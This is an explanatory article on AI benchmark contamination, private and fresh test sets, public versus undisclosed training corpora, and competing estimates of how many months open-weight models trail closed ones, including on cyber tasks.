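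OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much a model had seen the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting them and recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead until it had built new tests. OpenAI sells competing models, so it isn't a neutral judge of which tests to retire. But its explanation is convincing, because models that had memorised details would score higher on an underspecified test. Two equally skilled models could therefore rank differently because one was trained on more of these projects' history.

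### Private tests

In a private test, the evaluator withholds the questions or the answers. Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight in its index in September 2026 "to prevent gaming", and they make up 60 percent of version 5.

The new version changed a widely discussed result, the gap between the best open model and the best closed one. Mozilla's September edition had announced that open models had caught up on capability, citing a gap of three points on the same index. In version 5, Artificial Analysis found a gap of 12 points. This counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, although its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not yet released the parameters. The gap was 26 points when only models that people could already download were counted as open.

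The change in tasks could have widened the gap even if the earlier public tests weren't contaminated. Along with the change in privacy, Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two and revised three others. Kimi trailed by 27 points on a private set of physics questions, but it trailed by slightly more on Terminal-Bench-Science (34 percent to 63) and HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions (37 percent to 68), neither of which Artificial Analysis describes as private. Kimi came first of all the models on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

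*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. We would expect this difference if open models' public scores were more inflated than closed models', but the private benchmarks also cover different tasks and may be harder.

A cleaner check would compare a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind. Artificial Analysis could run this check with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It published a subset of the questions, chosen so that models would score about the same on the public and private parts. If a later model does much better on the public part, contamination is the likely cause. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that the model was not contaminated, as the MuSR experiment showed.

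Private tests also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyone else has to trust one organisation's judgement that the questions are valid. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, fewer people could have noticed that its unit tests were underspecified. The questions also don't stay entirely private. To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send them to the company, which might store them and train on them later.

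A private test can be based on public material. FrontierCode's private tasks involve real open-source projects, so a model may well have trained on the surrounding code. A developer can also prepare a model for the kind of task that a private test is known to contain.

### Questions newer than the training data

Evaluators can also write questions after the models have finished training. If the questions are new, the models cannot have seen them. The training data may still contain the answers, for example when a question is about an old Wikipedia article.

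The rule that Meyer and colleagues proposed for forecasting models also applies here, so a ranking has to use questions newer than every competing model's training data. When that data is undisclosed, evaluators have to take the developer's word for its cutoff date.

Benchmark questions can end up in the training data of later models, so some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly add new ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this costs money and makes progress harder to interpret, because a higher score next year might mean a better model or easier questions. An evaluator could rerun older models on each new batch, but only while their developers still offer them.

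### Separating public from undisclosed corpora

A leaderboard can at least show which models outsiders can check. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues trained Gaggle, a small language model for search, and compared it with other base models, grouped by whether their pretraining data were public. The table shows some of the models. Core is DataComp-LM's average over 22 tasks.

| Model | Pretraining data | Parameters | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
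|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | Public | 3.3 billion | 283 billion | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| nanochat-d34 | Public | 2.2 billion | 89 billion | 33.8 | 25.7 |
| Puro 2B | Public | 2.0 billion | 1.4 trillion | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Public | 5.1 billion | 22.9 trillion | 55.4 | 66.4 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | Undisclosed | 3.4 billion | 15 trillion | 55.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Undisclosed | 4.6 billion | Not reported | 50.7 | 57.7 |
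| Qwen3.5-4B | Undisclosed | 4.2 billion | Not reported | 58.9 | 73.1 |

In the full comparison, the five models with undisclosed data average 52.4 on Core, and the six small models from other developers with public data average 43.2. Most of that gap comes from two of those six, which trained on 400 billion tokens or fewer. Without them, the public group averages 50.3. K2-Horizon and Granite, one from each group, have almost identical scores.

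The small models with public data were each trained on a different corpus, unlike the entries in the ImageNet challenge's main track, and Lin and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate any single factor. But because the data are public, anyone who doubts K2-Horizon's MMLU score can search its corpus for the test questions, which nobody outside IBM can do for Granite.

Undisclosed data are less of an obstacle when the parameters are available, because researchers can fine-tune the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same data to sort search results by relevance. At a shared learning rate, Gaggle beat Gemma and MiniCPM5-2B on seven search tests (54.4 against 53.7 and 53.0), although the other two models had higher Core and MMLU scores. At a lower learning rate, Gemma reached 54.6 and MiniCPM 55.1. Both the general benchmarks and the first fine-tuning run were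 therefore poor guides to small differences on this task.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found that it had lower cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different tasks, but a politician who heard only the first would think the model much more dangerous than one who heard only the second.

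Governments care about this gap because a company can restrict or monitor a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. If open-weight models trail by six months, defenders have about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Axios also reported that confusion over how to measure AI risk was slowing those preparations.

Recent estimates of the gap range from about three months to seven. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates. The British government's AI Security Institute published one too, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on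 Cyber?*

| Estimate | Tests | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

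The choice of tasks probably explains part of the range. Epoch AI's estimates are longer for cyber and furniture assembly than for general ability. Its cyber index is quite specialised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an earlier version as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure a model's ability to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. A model could be excellent at office work and still do badly on the index.

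But Raschka and Barry also measured different models. Barry's estimate is for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index in mid-October. Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters came out on 4 November. On Artificial Analysis's October index, Kimi scored 46 and GLM-5.3 scored 32, so the shorter lag is for what looks like a much stronger model. The cyber lag might well have been shorter too if Barry had measured Kimi. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, Raschka found a lag of 177 days on the general index, about as long as the cyber lag for GLM-5.3. The two headline figures therefore don't show that open-weight models are twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general.

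The measurement date matters because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi, which had matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. Averages over several months, like Epoch AI's general estimates, depend less on the day of measurement.

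The estimates also depend on how researchers convert scores to dates. Raschka looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one. Suppose that closed models reached 100 points in January and 140 in April, and an open-weight model scores 110 in October. Raschka's rule compares it with the April model and puts it six months behind. If we instead compare it with the last closed model it outscores, the January one, it is nine months behind. The two rules give similar answers when closed models improve in small steps, but very different ones after a big jump.

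Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies take months to release their models while Chinese companies keep improving theirs, which makes the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than they are. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing one, the real lag in capability would be about five months instead of three. The public release date is the right one to use for a business choosing between available models, but not for a government asking which laboratory is ahead.

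It is harder to say whether contamination distorts these estimates. A lag in months depends mainly on the order of the models, which may be fairly robust. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a measure of model quality, then recalculated it without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The correlation is high partly because the models differ so much in ability, and any unflagged contamination would remain in both rankings. The longer lags on private benchmarks are another reason to be less confident.

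The distances between models were much less stable than their order. Zhu used the quality measure to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI ability was falling, and got 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out the flagged benchmarks moved the estimate by 0.49 log points, or two thirds. Claims about how many points open-weight models trail by, or how fast that gap is closing, depend on these distances and deserve more suspicion than claims about the order.

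AISI's figures are probably the best evidence of a trend in cyber capabilities, because one organisation has tracked those capabilities since 2023. It found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* traces the lower figure to 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released four months earlier. Barry's later estimate is slightly longer, but it comes from different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

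For some decisions, a direct test of one model is more useful than any estimate of the gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Firefox's developers could respond by shipping fixes sooner, without knowing what GLM-5.3 was trained on or how many months it trails the best closed model.
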